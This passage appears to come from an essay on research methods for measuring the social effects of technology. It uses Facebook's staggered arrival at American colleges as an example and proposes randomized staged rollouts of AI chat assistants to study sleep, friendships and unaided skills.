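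The spread of Facebook provides something close to such a test. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of its staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook reached each whole college at once, so this estimate includes the effects of students' friends joining, which experiments on individual accounts leave out. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, and the colleges did not receive it in a random order.

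Tests of this kind are becoming harder to run on chat assistants. Zhao and colleagues note that the number of people who don't use AI is shrinking, and those who remain may have avoided it for reasons that also affect how they would fare with it. An employer or school system that introduces an assistant in stages could still run such a test by drawing lots for the order, then comparing the groups' sleep, friendships and unaided skills before the last group gets access. A year's gap between the first group and the last would leave time for a habit to form.
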